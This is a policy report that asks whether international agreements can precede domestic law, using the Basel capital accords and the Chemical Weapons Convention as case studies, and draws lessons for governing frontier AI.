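# International agreements that came before domestic regulation, and what they imply for frontier AI

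## How an international agreement can come before domestic law

Governments make rules for cross-border matters such as banking, chemical production and the taxation of large companies in one of two orders. In a domestic-first sequence, one or more states write rules for their own territory, and an international agreement later builds on them. In an agreement-first sequence, states agree on a common standard first, and their legislatures or regulators then write the domestic rules to carry it out. The agreement may be a treaty, which creates legal duties between states, or soft law, meaning standards that states agree to follow without being legally bound by a treaty.

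Whether domestic law or an international agreement should come first has become a practical question for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies in a few countries build these models, and people use them almost everywhere. Many people who want governments to control the risks think domestic regulation must come first, because a government cannot credibly promise other countries something it has no law to enforce.

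### The case for regulating at home first, and the case against

People who think domestic AI law should come first give different reasons. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want international rules but judge that agreements are years away, so Congress must act first. Their argument would no longer apply if an agreement came within reach. Brookings' *The US government should regulate AI* argues that progress at home will be key if the United States wants to lead international cooperation. An opinion article in The Hill goes further, warning that without robust domestic regulation, American positions in international forums "lack credibility".

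The credibility argument rests on the fact that a president or foreign minister negotiates an agreement, but a legislature passes the laws to carry it out and may refuse. Other governments know this, so they trust a promise less when it still depends on a future vote. A statute already in force removes most of that doubt, but not all, since the legislature can repeal it by the same procedure it used to pass it.

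Working domestic rules also give negotiators something tested to agree on. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a path on which governments first require companies to notify them of very large training runs, protect their models against theft, report large data centres and share safety test results. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes. A government with no such rules has less to offer in negotiations. Leicht (2025), in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, saw no American regulatory standard that the United States could export. This matters because the United States hosts so much frontier AI development that an agreement without it would fail.

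Each government also needs an agency to collect reports from companies, inspect their sites and answer questions from other governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how neither the United States nor China has settled on one. The American process for evaluating models is voluntary and incomplete, and agencies compete over it, while China lacks a body with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier AI. This is an obstacle to keeping an agreement but a weaker reason for delaying one, because a treaty can require each party to set up the agency, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

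States are reluctant to burden their own firms alone. Suppose two states would each accept a costly safety rule if the other did too. Neither moves first, because a rule in one country alone sends investment to the other and leaves much of the danger in place. An agreement lets them act together. Chatham House describes governments behaving much like this. The European Union has shifted from safety towards competitiveness, under industry pressure and for fear of an American backlash, and a British government that had pledged to regulate AI turned to securing American investment. But the rivalry that deters domestic rules can also block an agreement. Chatham House finds that competition between the United States and China has brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill.

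Domestic rules also have a limited reach. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they run and rates sixteen as usable by a single government, which can enforce directly against companies on its territory. A determined company can still run its models elsewhere. The paper says the advantage of a multilateral body is that it can check whether others comply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that checking compliance will probably take international cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, and that the harm would not stop at borders. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) urged Britain to legislate early and set a model for others, but accepted that no state could build a system of mutual safety assurances alone. Britain has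 since chosen to seek international principles before a domestic AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The two camps are partly concerned with different problems, and both can be right about the same country. Those who put domestic law first doubt that a state can keep its promise without such a law already in place, while those who put the agreement first doubt that the state will ever pass the law by itself.

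### Two routes into domestic law

A treaty reaches domestic law in steps. Negotiators agree on a text, and governments sign it. After signing, a state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty's main duties begin only once the state has ratified it, or formally accepted it as binding, and the treaty has entered into force, which often requires a set number of ratifications. If the treaty calls for new domestic law, the legislature passes a statute to carry it out, called an implementing act.

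The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of select depositary terms* explains that the interval between signing and ratifying a treaty gives states time to win approval at home and enact the necessary legislation. This ordinary procedure answers part of the credibility objection, because a government can sign with no law in place, get the law through its legislature, and only then bind itself.

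In the United States, this route can require two separate votes. The president negotiates and signs a treaty, but two thirds of the Senate must consent before the president can ratify it. If the treaty needs an implementing act, the act must then pass both chambers of Congress. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress, notes that it is unsettled whether Congress has a duty to pass it. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives was obliged to fund the Jay Treaty with Britain. James Madison replied that the House had to use its own judgement, and no court has ever decided the point. Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by concluding an executive agreement, which still binds the country internationally but may also need a statute.

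American law allows for some international agreements to be made before the rules that carry them out. A 2022 act requires the Secretary of State to send Congress a monthly list of new agreements and to state any new legal authority each will require. The act also records Congress's view that the executive should not make international commitments to specific legislative text without permission.

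Whether a treaty needs a statute depends on the country and the treaty's content. International law generally lets each state decide how to carry out its commitments. In Britain, a treaty changes domestic law only through an Act of Parliament. American courts directly apply some treaty provisions, called self-executing provisions. Non-self-executing provisions also bind the United States towards other countries, but until Congress legislates, American courts cannot enforce them and existing domestic law on the same matter continues to govern.

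Treaties aimed at the conduct of companies usually need a statute, because only states are parties to them. Such a treaty therefore tends to require each state to pass a prohibition. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is non-self-executing in American law, is an example. *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States* (2013), on the law blog Opinio Juris, explains that each party must adopt measures that "prohibit natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory" from doing what the treaty forbids (a legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties). According to Mulligan, lower American courts have suggested that treaty provisions creating criminal liability or raising revenue always require an act of Congress, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress alone.

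If the legislature never passes the act, the state breaches its obligations to its treaty partners while its companies break no domestic law. The domestic-first claim is right about this, and the the same problem applies to frontier AI, because companies train the models and any treaty limit on training would have to bind them. A statute must therefore exist by the time the treaty's duties begin, but this does not mean it must exist when negotiations start.

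Soft law can usually become domestic regulation without ratification or a vote in the legislature, because regulators often already have broad statutory powers to write detailed rules for an industry. They can agree a standard with their counterparts abroad and then adopt it as a rule under those powers, as bank supervisors did with the Basel standards on bank capital. According to Mulligan, a non-binding instrument may carry moral and political weight but does not modify existing legal authority, so a regulator who lacked the power to impose a rule before the agreement still lacks it afterwards. Some domestic law must therefore come first, though a general mandate may be enough even if it does not contain the specific rule. When soft law calls for new crimes, as the international standards against money laundering do, governments must return to their legislatures.

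### When an agreement can claim credit for a law

An international agreement may have had no influence on a law that followed it. A bank failure or a poison gas attack can prompt diplomats and legislators to act at the same time, and the legislators may take longer. A claim that the agreement caused the law needs evidence that the agreement came first, that the law copies its content, and that the law would probably not have passed otherwise.

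An agreement has several dates: the day negotiators settled the text, the day a given state signed it, the day that state ratified it and the day it entered into force. If a parliament passes a statute between signature and ratification, the agreement still came first, because its text was already fixed. But if a ministry had drafted the bill before the talks began and its negotiators carried the bill's wording into the treaty, the domestic proposal came first, even though the statute has the later date.

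Copied content is better evidence, provided that the copied part matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act uses the definition of an AI system published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. This does not show that the OECD drove the Act, because a shared definition fixes what a law is about, and the Act's duties and fines go well beyond anything in the OECD's non-binding principles. Thresholds, prohibitions and reporting duties that closely match an agreement are much stronger evidence of its influence. Agreements that consist of broad principles are hard to test in this way, because they contain little text for a legislature to copy.

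To judge whether an agreement led to a domestic law, we usually need to know what the country would have done without the agreement, which is the hardest thing to establish. Useful evidence includes earlier bills that failed, ministers who told parliament that the country had to comply, and similar countries that stayed outside the agreement and passed no such law.

Court rulings occasionally show clearly whether a domestic law depended on an international agreement. In the 1910s Congress passed a statute to protect migratory birds, but two federal district courts held that it invaded powers the Constitution reserves to the states. The United States then concluded a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, in 1916, and Congress passed an implementing act in 1918. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) the Supreme Court upheld the new act. It reasoned that even if the earlier rulings were correct,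 they no longer applied once a valid treaty existed, because Congress has the power to carry out treaties. The episode is therefore strong evidence that the treaty made a durable law possible, but it is an awkward example of an agreement coming first, because Congress had already legislated before the treaty.

The discussion above covers only whether states pass laws. A state can also pass the required law without applying it, which is known as paper compliance. An agreement that produces only paper compliance has achieved much less than it appears from the laws alone.

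### Who had a rule before the agreement

Even a law that clearly exists because of an agreement may be weak evidence about whether domestic regulation has to come first. The strength of that evidence depends on what regulation other states, especially the leading ones, already had in force when they agreed.

In the simplest pattern, negotiators write an international standard before any state has a relevant rule, and every legislature follows. One well-documented case would refute the claim that domestic regulation always comes first. Such cases are hard to prove because some country usually has a statute on a related subject that a sceptic can call a forerunner.

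In another pattern, one leading state already had a domestic rule, and an agreement modeled on this prototype rule spread it to other countries. The United States made money laundering a crime in 1986, four years before the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, issued its first recommendations on the subject. In such cases, domestic law came first for the state with the prototype, while the agreement came first for countries that had no rule until the standard reached them. Belfield's plan for AI would follow the same sequence. Early movers would regulate at home, and an agreement would then bar exports of advanced chips to any state without a certified regime of its own. The export bar is a form of market-access pressure, in which foreign markets, banks or governments treat a state or firm worse for not meeting a standard.

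A prototype can also spread to other countries without any agreement. Caputo and colleagues hoped for a "London Effect", in which a British law would influence how companies and governments abroad behave. Where that happens, only the additional effects should be credited to the agreement.

In the remaining pattern, a small group of leading states agrees on a standard, and the rest of the world adopts it later, often with little say in it. The Basel capital standard of 1988, for example, came from the central banks and supervisors of a dozen rich countries. Agreement within such a group directly addresses each state's fear of burdening only its own firms, because its main competitors accept the same standard. Countries outside the group must then decide whether to adopt a standard that already exists, and they may lose business if they don't.

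Counting the countries that legislated after an agreement cannot distinguish these patterns, because in each of them a hundred countries may legislate after the signing. The distinction matters a great deal for frontier AI, since evidence that smaller states adopt a standard once it exists tells us almost nothing about whether the United States or China would accept one before regulating at home. This report therefore sorts the historical cases by what the leading states had in law when they agreed. Some cases fit two patterns, as when a small group of leading states starts from one member's prototype.

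## The Basel accords on bank capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, what would be left for its owners if it sold everything it had and repaid everyone it owed. Losses on loans reduce the owners' stake first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors are at risk. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. Suppose shareholders expect 15% a year and depositors accept 8%. A bank that funds each $100 of loans with $6 of capital instead of $3 pays an extra $0.21 a year (7% of $3). Profit margins in international lending were often below 1%, so a rival holding only $3 could charge borrowers less and take the bank's customers.

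A government that raises the requirement on its own puts its banks at this disadvantage. In the Basel Capital Accord of 1988, a group of rich countries raised it together. The Accord came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Central bank governors set up the Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets. The Committee cannot bind states, so its standards are soft law.

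### From the debt crisis to the Accord

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other Latin American governments soon followed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, later calculated that the nine largest US banks had lent developing countries nearly three times the banks' own capital. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, hosts the Committee in Basel, Switzerland. According to its *History of the Basel Committee*, the Committee was already worried that capital was falling at the main international banks while their risks grew, and the crisis increased that worry.

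The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to the debtor countries, needed more money from its members, and Congress had to approve the American share. According to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024), Congress used the debate over this funding to demand a review of capital requirements for large American banks. Congress also asked for these requirements to converge internationally, because it feared that American banks would otherwise lose business to foreign ones.

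Both demands went into the International Lending Supervision Act of November 1983. The Act ordered federal regulators to set minimum capital levels and let them enforce those levels against individual banks. The enforcement power mattered because a federal appeals court had earlier that year set aside a regulator's order telling one bank to raise its capital. According to the GAO, the audit agency of Congress, regulators also had to examine banks for country risk (the danger that borrowers across a whole country stop paying) and consider it when judging a bank's capital.

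Other provisions concerned foreign governments. The U.S. Code (2016) requires the regulators to consult foreign supervisors with the aim of reaching consistent policies. The section containing the domestic capital requirements also provides that the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, "shall encourage" other major banking countries to maintain and, where appropriate, strengthen the capital of their international banks.

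American banks complained most about Japan. Japanese banks had long operated with much less capital than American and most European banks. By Amrein's account, they controlled about an eighth of banking assets in the United States, while the two countries were already in a trade dispute. In 1984 Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed a minimum capital level of 5% of total assets to the central bank governors in Basel, who rejected it. American regulators still acted at home, agreeing in 1985 on a common minimum of 5.5% of total assets for primary capital, which was mostly shareholders' equity and reserves against bad loans.

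The Basel Committee was trying to compare banks across countries that defined capital in different ways. In January 1987 the United States and Britain bypassed it with a bilateral agreement on a common definition of capital, a method for weighting assets by risk, and the inclusion of commitments, such as guarantees, that do not appear on a bank's balance sheet. New York and London were the leading centres of international banking, so foreign banks had reason to fear that the two governments would require them to meet the new standard to do business there. Japan joined later that year. The remaining members of the Committee could either negotiate over a standard that three leading states had accepted or stay outside it. Amrein describes how this sped up the talks. The Committee had a common framework by December 1987, and the governors approved the final Accord in July 1988.

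The American sequence is therefore mixed. Congress legislated five years before the Accord, and regulators had a numerical minimum in force three years before it. The statute called for both higher capital at home and an international agreement, but the duty to raise capital did not depend on the duty to seek an agreement. The Accord then replaced a crude American rule with a more elaborate one that foreign competitors also had to meet.

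Other members also had their own rules. Switzerland had written minimum capital ratios into law in the 1930s. British supervisors already measured capital against weighted assets, though the Banking Acts of 1979 and 1987 required only that capital be "appropriate" and left the level to the Bank of England. An advisory committee of the European Economic Community had devised a system for observing banks, with weights of 0, 20 and 100% but no minimum. Amrein concludes that much of the Basel Committee's knowledge came from this domestic and European work. It is fair to say that the parts of the Accord existed at home first, but no country had combined one definition of capital, one set of weights and one minimum number, as the Accord made standard.

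### How the 8% rule works

The Accord required internationally active banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A bank calculated its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a percentage that reflected the borrower's risk of default, then adding up the results. The main weights were 0% for bonds of governments in OECD countries, 20% for loans to banks in those countries, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. National regulators could use a 10% weight for some public bodies.

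A bank with assets of 100 might look like this:

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 40 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to other banks | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Home mortgages | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Loans to companies | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 34 |

The bank needs capital of 8% of 34, or 2.72. If it instead lent the whole 100 to companies, it would need 8. Under the American rule of 1985, it would have needed 5.5 of primary capital in either case, so the rule gave it no reason to prefer safer assets.

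At least half of the required capital, 1.36 in the example, had to be Tier 1, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could be Tier 2, a wider category that included hidden reserves and subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts. Amrein describes the two tiers as a compromise between national traditions. British supervisors regarded subordinated debt as comparable to equity, and Swiss banks had counted hidden reserves since 1961. Japan won its banks the right to count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings. These gains were enormous during the Tokyo stock market boom of the late 1980s.

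The 8% figure was also a compromise. Charles Goodhart, who wrote a history of the Committee, held that it "emerged naturally" because most banks already had ratios of 7 to 10%. Amrein also cites research by Alexis Drach, who found proposals for 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987. The Committee's calculations showed that French and Japanese banks had too little capital for the levels under discussion, while British and American banks could reach them only by counting subordinated debt. The two accounts are compatible, since the members started higher and settled on a level that most of their large banks could meet.

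### How the Accord entered domestic law

In the United States, regulators issued the Accord's requirements as guidelines in early 1989. Congress did not have to vote, because the 1983 Act had already given the regulators the power to set minimum capital. The regulators also kept a minimum based on unweighted assets, so the Accord added to domestic regulation without fully replacing it.

The European Community adopted two directives in 1989, one defining capital and the other setting the ratio, and its member states then had to make their laws comply. These directives are good evidence that the Accord shaped the law. The Community had spent more than a decade on its own approach, with its own weights and no minimum, yet Amrein finds that the directives mostly translated the Accord into European law. They also covered banks that did no international business, which the Accord did not require.

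In December 1988, Japan's Ministry of Finance issued administrative guidance, a form of informal instruction that Japanese banks rarely defied, telling banks to meet the ratio. Parliament did not give capital ratios an explicit basis in the Banking Act until 1992. Among the leading states, Japan is the clearest case of an agreement coming before domestic regulation. Its large banks fell short of the capital levels under discussion, its government had shown little wish to raise their ratios, and it joined after the two main financial centres had made a deal.

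By the late 1990s the Accord had spread well beyond the countries that wrote it. More than a hundred countries had adopted some version of it, including, according to the Bank for International Settlements, virtually all those with active international banks. Adopters outside the original group had no vote on the text and no legal obligation to follow it, but they faced several pressures to adopt it.

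A bank from a country with weak rules might find it harder to open a branch abroad. After a scandal at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, a 1991 American law required the Federal Reserve to consider a foreign bank's capital and check how well its home country supervised it before letting it open an office. Other banks and rating agencies also used the 8% ratio to judge a bank's credit, so a bank that could not report it might pay more to borrow. This is market-access pressure, though much of it came from private lenders' decisions rather than a formal public list like the one FATF keeps of countries with weak money-laundering controls.

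International institutions added to the pressure. In 1996 the G7 finance ministers called for effective supervision in all important financial markets, including emerging ones. The Committee responded in 1997 with 25 core principles for banking supervision, which it wrote with supervisors from outside its membership. Under these principles, countries should hold their internationally active banks to at least the Accord's capital standard. From 1999 the IMF and the World Bank assessed countries against the principles, and governments that needed IMF loans had particular reason to do well.

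Formally adopting the Accord also took little work. A supervisor in a small country could copy a short, ready-made rule under powers it already held, and many probably did so because they thought it good practice. The number of adopting countries is therefore a poor measure of the Accord's effect, because some would have tightened their rules anyway and others changed little beyond their written rules.

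### Shared stability or shifted costs

Political scientists disagree about why the leading states reached the Accord. Ethan Kapstein, in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), argued that they had a shared interest in stability. Every regulator wanted safer banks but feared putting its own at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. The debt crisis convinced regulators that weak banks in one country endangered banks in others, and supervisors increasingly agreed that risk-weighting was the right way to measure capital. The United States and Britain then used their position to turn this consensus into a rule. In Kapstein's view, almost everyone gained because a bank failure in one country was less likely to spread.

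Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the Accord mainly moved costs from American banks to foreign ones. American voters resented paying for the banks' mistakes, and the banks opposed higher capital requirements unless their rivals had to meet them too. An international standard let American politicians satisfy both groups at the expense of Japanese banks. If the Accord had benefited everyone, they reasoned, the United States would not have needed the implied threat of closing its market.

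The negotiating history fits this second account better in some respects. The governors rejected Volcker's proposal in 1984, when a shared interest in stability should already have been strong, and the talks moved quickly only after the bilateral deal. Congress had also asked for convergence because it was concerned about competition. But European supervisors had been working on common capital measures since the 1970s for reasons that had little to do with Japan, and without that work the Committee would have had much less to build on after the bilateral deal.

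If the Accord was meant to shift costs to Japan, its early results were poor. John Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, tracked bank share prices around the announcements that led to the Accord and found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32%. He concluded that the Accord had failed to remove the Japanese banks' advantage in funding costs. The concession on unrealised gains had probably softened the rule. These findings suggest that Japan bargained effectively, though they don't refute Oatley and Nabors, whose argument is about what American officials wanted.

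I think Kapstein better explains the Accord's content, while Oatley and Nabors better explain its timing. The two accounts also imply different conditions for repeating it. Regulators need a common diagnosis of the danger if Kapstein is right, whereas if Oatley and Nabors are right, at least one leading state needs domestic pressure to act and a market that foreign firms cannot do without.

### What the Accord achieved

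*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (1999), by a Basel Committee working group led by Patricia Jackson, found that the average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at major banks in the Group of Ten countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The Committee announced in September 1993 that all of those countries' banks with substantial international business met the minimum.

It is hard to say how much of this the Accord caused. The average was above 8% before the Accord took effect, so the rule directly constrained only the weaker banks. In 1991 Congress required regulators to intervene in poorly capitalised banks, and American bank profits recovered soon afterwards. A bank can also raise its ratio without raising capital, by replacing company loans with government bonds. Many American banks bought government bonds in the early 1990s, and economists argued at the time about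 whether the Accord had reduced lending to businesses.

Critics thought 8% far too low. Half of it could be Tier 2 capital, and Tier 1 could include some instruments other than ordinary shares, so a bank could comply with ordinary shareholders' equity of about 2% of its risk-weighted assets. In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig proposed equity of 20 to 30% of total assets, without risk weights. They also disputed the banks' claim that equity is expensive, arguing that shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return. That would shrink the 7-percentage-point gap assumed at the start of this section.

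The weights attracted just as much criticism. Loans to a sound multinational company and to a struggling start-up both carried a 100% weight, so a bank seeking a higher return on its capital had a reason to choose the riskier one. OECD membership was a crude guide to whether a government would repay. Mexico joined in May 1994 and suffered a currency crisis that December. Short-term loans to banks outside the OECD carried 20% and longer ones 100%, which encouraged the kind of short-term lending that creditors withdrew from East Asia in 1997. The Accord also covered only the risk that borrowers would not repay. In 1996 the Committee added a capital requirement for losses on trading in bonds, shares and currencies, to apply from the end of 1997.

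Some countries complied mainly on paper. A bank's capital ratio means little if the bank values bad loans as though the borrowers will repay, and supervisors who fear a crisis may allow this. After Tokyo share prices fell by more than a third in 1990, the unrealised gains that Japanese banks had counted as capital shrank, and regulators tolerated generous accounting to keep reported ratios above 8%. The Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan reported a ratio above 10% in March 1998, and the government nationalised it as insolvent that October. In *Governing Finance* (2008), Andrew Walter described similar "mock compliance" with international financial standards in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian crisis. Their governments adopted the rules under outside pressure, but supervisors enforced them loosely on domestic banks when full enforcement would have been costly.

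### How the United States delayed the later accords

The Committee replaced the Accord in June 2004 with Basel II, which let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate risk. The European Union put it into law in 2006. American officials had helped design it, but American regulators did not issue a final rule until December 2007 and required it only for the largest banks. Those banks then had to run the new calculations alongside the old ones for a trial period, which none completed until 2014, ten years after the agreement.

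By then the financial crisis of 2007–2009 had exposed how little capital many banks held. Basel III, which the Committee agreed in 2010, raised the minimum for ordinary shareholders' equity to 4.5% of weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. It also introduced a minimum based on unweighted assets, similar in principle to the one Volcker had suggested in 1984. American regulators adopted most of this in 2013.

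Since 2012 the Committee has also checked whether its members adopt the standards, through its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. It publishes regular reports on adoption, and teams of experts from other member countries compare each member's rules with the agreed text. According to the Bank for International Settlements, many governments corrected their rules during these reviews. In December 2014 the reviewers rated American rules "largely compliant" and the European Union's "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The European Union still kept some of the exemptions they had criticised, including lighter requirements for loans to small businesses, and the Committee could not penalise it.

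These reviews compare written rules, so they can miss differences in how banks apply them. In 2013 the Committee asked banks to use their own models to calculate the risk of identical hypothetical portfolios. For a bank with a true capital ratio of 10%, differences between the models could move the reported figure by up to 2 percentage points in either direction. This was one reason for the final part of Basel III, completed in December 2017, which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models.

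American bankers and officials call this final part the "Basel III endgame". Members were to apply it from January 2022 but postponed the date by a year because of the pandemic. American regulators did not publish a proposal until July 2023, after the new date had passed. It would have raised requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%, and the banks lobbied hard against it. A revised plan in 2024 cut the increase to 9% for the largest banks (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026), but the plan never became a rule.

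In March 2026 the regulators dropped the 2023 version and started again, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Staff figures in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) show that the new package would reduce requirements for the largest banks by 2.4%, or by 4.8% together with planned changes to stress tests, in which the regulator estimates a bank's losses in a severe recession. The reduction comes mostly from a smaller surcharge on the largest banks, as Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (2026). She expected the Basel part by itself to raise requirements slightly.

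The proposed rule also differs from the agreed text. It is more lenient on some fee-earning businesses, such as credit cards, and gives banks more credit for diversified trading positions. But it is stricter about banks using their own models for the risk of borrowers not repaying. Basel III still allows this within limits, while the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would end it. Federal Reserve staff told the board that countries normally make such adjustments and that the proposal was broadly consistent with the Basel standards.

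Bowman has called American adoption "long overdue" and described it as a commitment the United States made in 2017. According to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), the Federal Reserve's board scheduled its final vote for 10 December 2026, nine years after the agreement and almost four years after the postponed deadline. Regulators could adopt the 1988 Accord quickly because they needed no new vote in Congress, but the same freedom let them propose, withdraw and rewrite the endgame rule as their leadership changed.

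The delay has also affected other members. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its own version to January 2027, saying it wanted more clarity about American plans, and the European Union has put off the part covering trading until the same date. Both feared that their banks would lose business to American rivals under lighter rules, much as American banks had feared losing business to Japanese ones in the 1980s. In 1987 the United States and Britain could press Japan because they controlled access to the markets in New York and London. No member has tried to press the United States in a similar way, and their own banks need access to the American market.

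## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its implementing acts

Bank supervisors could adopt the Basel standards under powers they already had, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required new statutes in nearly every country that joined, because it applies to private companies as well as armies. A treaty that covered only military sites would have been easy to evade, because factories that make pesticides, dyes and medicines use some of the same chemicals and equipment as factories that make nerve gas. In the 1980s Iraq bought ingredients for its chemical weapons from Western companies, partly by claiming that it wanted to make pesticides.

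The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires parties to destroy any they have. It also opens privately owned chemical plants to international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

### What chemical companies must do

Under the Convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and in an amount that fits that purpose. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a weapon in an artillery shell. The definition also covers poisons invented after 1993.

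A definition this broad gives inspectors little idea of where to look, so the Convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Negotiators chose the chemicals for their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial value, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from NACWC, the agency that administers the treaty in India. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and chemicals very close to them, which have few peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks but can also be turned into mustard gas in one step.

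A plant's duties depend on how much it handles in a year:

| Chemicals | Examples | Plant must declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams, for most laboratories | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne (1 or 100 kg for the most toxic) | 10 tonnes (10 kg or 1 tonne for the most toxic) |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
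| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes (30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes |

Companies report to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, declarations of the past year's activity are due within 90 days of the year's end, and forecasts for the listed chemicals are due 60 or 90 days before the next year begins.

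In a routine inspection, OPCW inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW has cut back these inspections in recent years, but its members have agreed to restore the number to 241 in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, at very short notice. The inspected state may shield sensitive equipment from view but has no right to refuse the inspection. No party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first quarter-century.

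### Article VII and the duty to legislate

Article VII requires each party to extend the Convention's bans to people and companies through domestic law. Each party must make violations a crime, including when its own nationals commit them abroad. It must also set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also requires national measures, but it has no inspectors.

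Since 2013, the OPCW has judged national laws against a list of "initial measures", the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no plants large enough to declare. Besides crimes and penalties, the list includes legal definitions, controls on the trade in scheduled chemicals and a power to issue detailed regulations. Countries with larger plants need further rules requiring companies to file declarations, admit inspectors and help them on site.

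Britain implemented the convention through the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which makes it a crime to use, make or possess a chemical weapon, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Anyone who makes or keeps a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence. Ministers can demand the information that Britain must declare, and OPCW inspectors have a right of entry.

### What governments had already done

The leading states were already familiar with much of the Convention's subject matter. In 1985, after United Nations investigators had confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, Australia invited other exporting countries to coordinate their controls. The resulting Australia Group is an informal arrangement whose members agree which chemicals should need an export licence and then apply their own export laws. The United States controlled chemical exports in this way well before it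 joined the Convention.

The United States had also decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons. Steven Bowman's briefing for Congress, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), recounts that by the early 1980s the Defense Department considered about 90% of the stockpile obsolete, and that Congress ordered its destruction in 1985. The expected cost rose from at most $2 billion in 1985 to $23.7 billion in 2002, and the army did not finish until 2023. The treaty added an international deadline and international monitoring to a programme already under way.

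The United States and the Soviet Union had begun to inspect each other too. In 1989 they agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles and hold trial inspections. In June 1990 they agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of what they had, under mutual inspection, but this second agreement never took effect. Both agreements concerned military stocks and the factories that had produced them.

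Before the Convention, no leading state had a law that required ordinary chemical companies to report their output to an international body or admit its inspectors. Pollution and workplace safety inspectors already visited American plants, so the industry was used to regulation, but these inspectors looked for different things and answered only to American authorities. The nearest forerunner, in West Germany, also came from an international agreement. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make chemical weapons, and a body of the Western European Union, a defence alliance, made limited checks on German plants.

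### Why the American chemical industry supported the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented most large American producers, advised the American negotiators during the 1980s and campaigned for ratification in 1997. The Iraqi purchases had embarrassed the industry, and many companies were still trying to regain public trust after the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies also had little to lose from the ban itself, since almost none sold Schedule 1 chemicals.

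They were much more worried about inspections. An inspector who walks through a plant can learn about its processes, production rates and customers, which is information a competitor would want. Between 1988 and 1991, many governments held trial inspections at home to test whether inspectors could do their job without exposing trade secrets. One American trial took place in 1989 at a chemical plant in West Virginia. The trials showed companies what inspectors needed to see, and negotiators used the results to write rules on access and confidentiality. Steven Bowman reports that the manufacturers' association and its pharmaceutical counterpart strongly endorsed the confidentiality measures.

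The paperwork was light for most firms. Many American companies handled too little of the relevant chemicals to report anything, and others would have to file only a one-page form. The burden fell mainly on companies that dealt in large amounts of the chemicals most useful for weapons.

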